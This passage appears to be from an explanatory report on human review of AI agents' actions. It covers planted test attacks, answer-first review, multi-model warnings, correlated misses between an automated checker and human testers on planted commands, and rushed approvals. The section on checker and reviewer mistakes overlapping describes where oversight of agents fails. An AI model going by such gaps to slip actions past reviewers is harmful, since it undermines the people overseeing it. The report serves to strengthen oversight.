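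A company can plant test cases, which are harmless imitations of attacks, in the reviewers' work and count how many they catch. The catch rate helps the company decide whether human approval is worth requiring. About 100 test cases are enough to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. Test cases may also keep reviewers alert by making suspicious items more common, but Anthropic's study used only one per person, so it couldn't measure this effect. The imitations need to resemble current attacks, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests.

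Reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the model's, which makes it harder to adopt the model's view without noticing. Chanda and colleagues used this order, and their doctors' accuracy rose by nearly 12 points. They didn't compare it with showing the advice first, so the gain may have come from the advice itself. Everett and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion, and both improved on conventional resources. The evidence for having reviewers answer first is therefore modest. This approach also suits a diagnosis or a dismissal better than a shell command, because a reviewer can't easily predict which command an agent should run next.

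A warning from other models can direct a reviewer's attention to the right case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so the traffic light's separate contribution is unknown.

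Adding a second human reviewer is another option, but Anthropic's test with planted commands suggests that two reviewers' mistakes can overlap, even when one reviewer is a machine. The automated checker missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The human testers caught only six of those, compared with the 16 or so expected if their mistakes had been independent of the checker's. Two people with the same training who look at the same screen may share even more mistakes, so it makes sense to give the second reviewer a different source of information.

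In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent an average of just under eight seconds on each. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took about 4.5 minutes to correct each AI-written note. These tasks are too different to compare directly, but eight seconds isn't enough to phone a supplier or read a contract. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. A company that counts only faster work as a benefit of AI may therefore remove the time people use to improve the work.

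None of these experiments isolates the effect of authority. Participants could refuse an action without annoying a manager or missing a deadline, which employees often can't do. A company can at least record how often managers overrule a refusal, and stop judging reviewers by how many actions they approve per hour.
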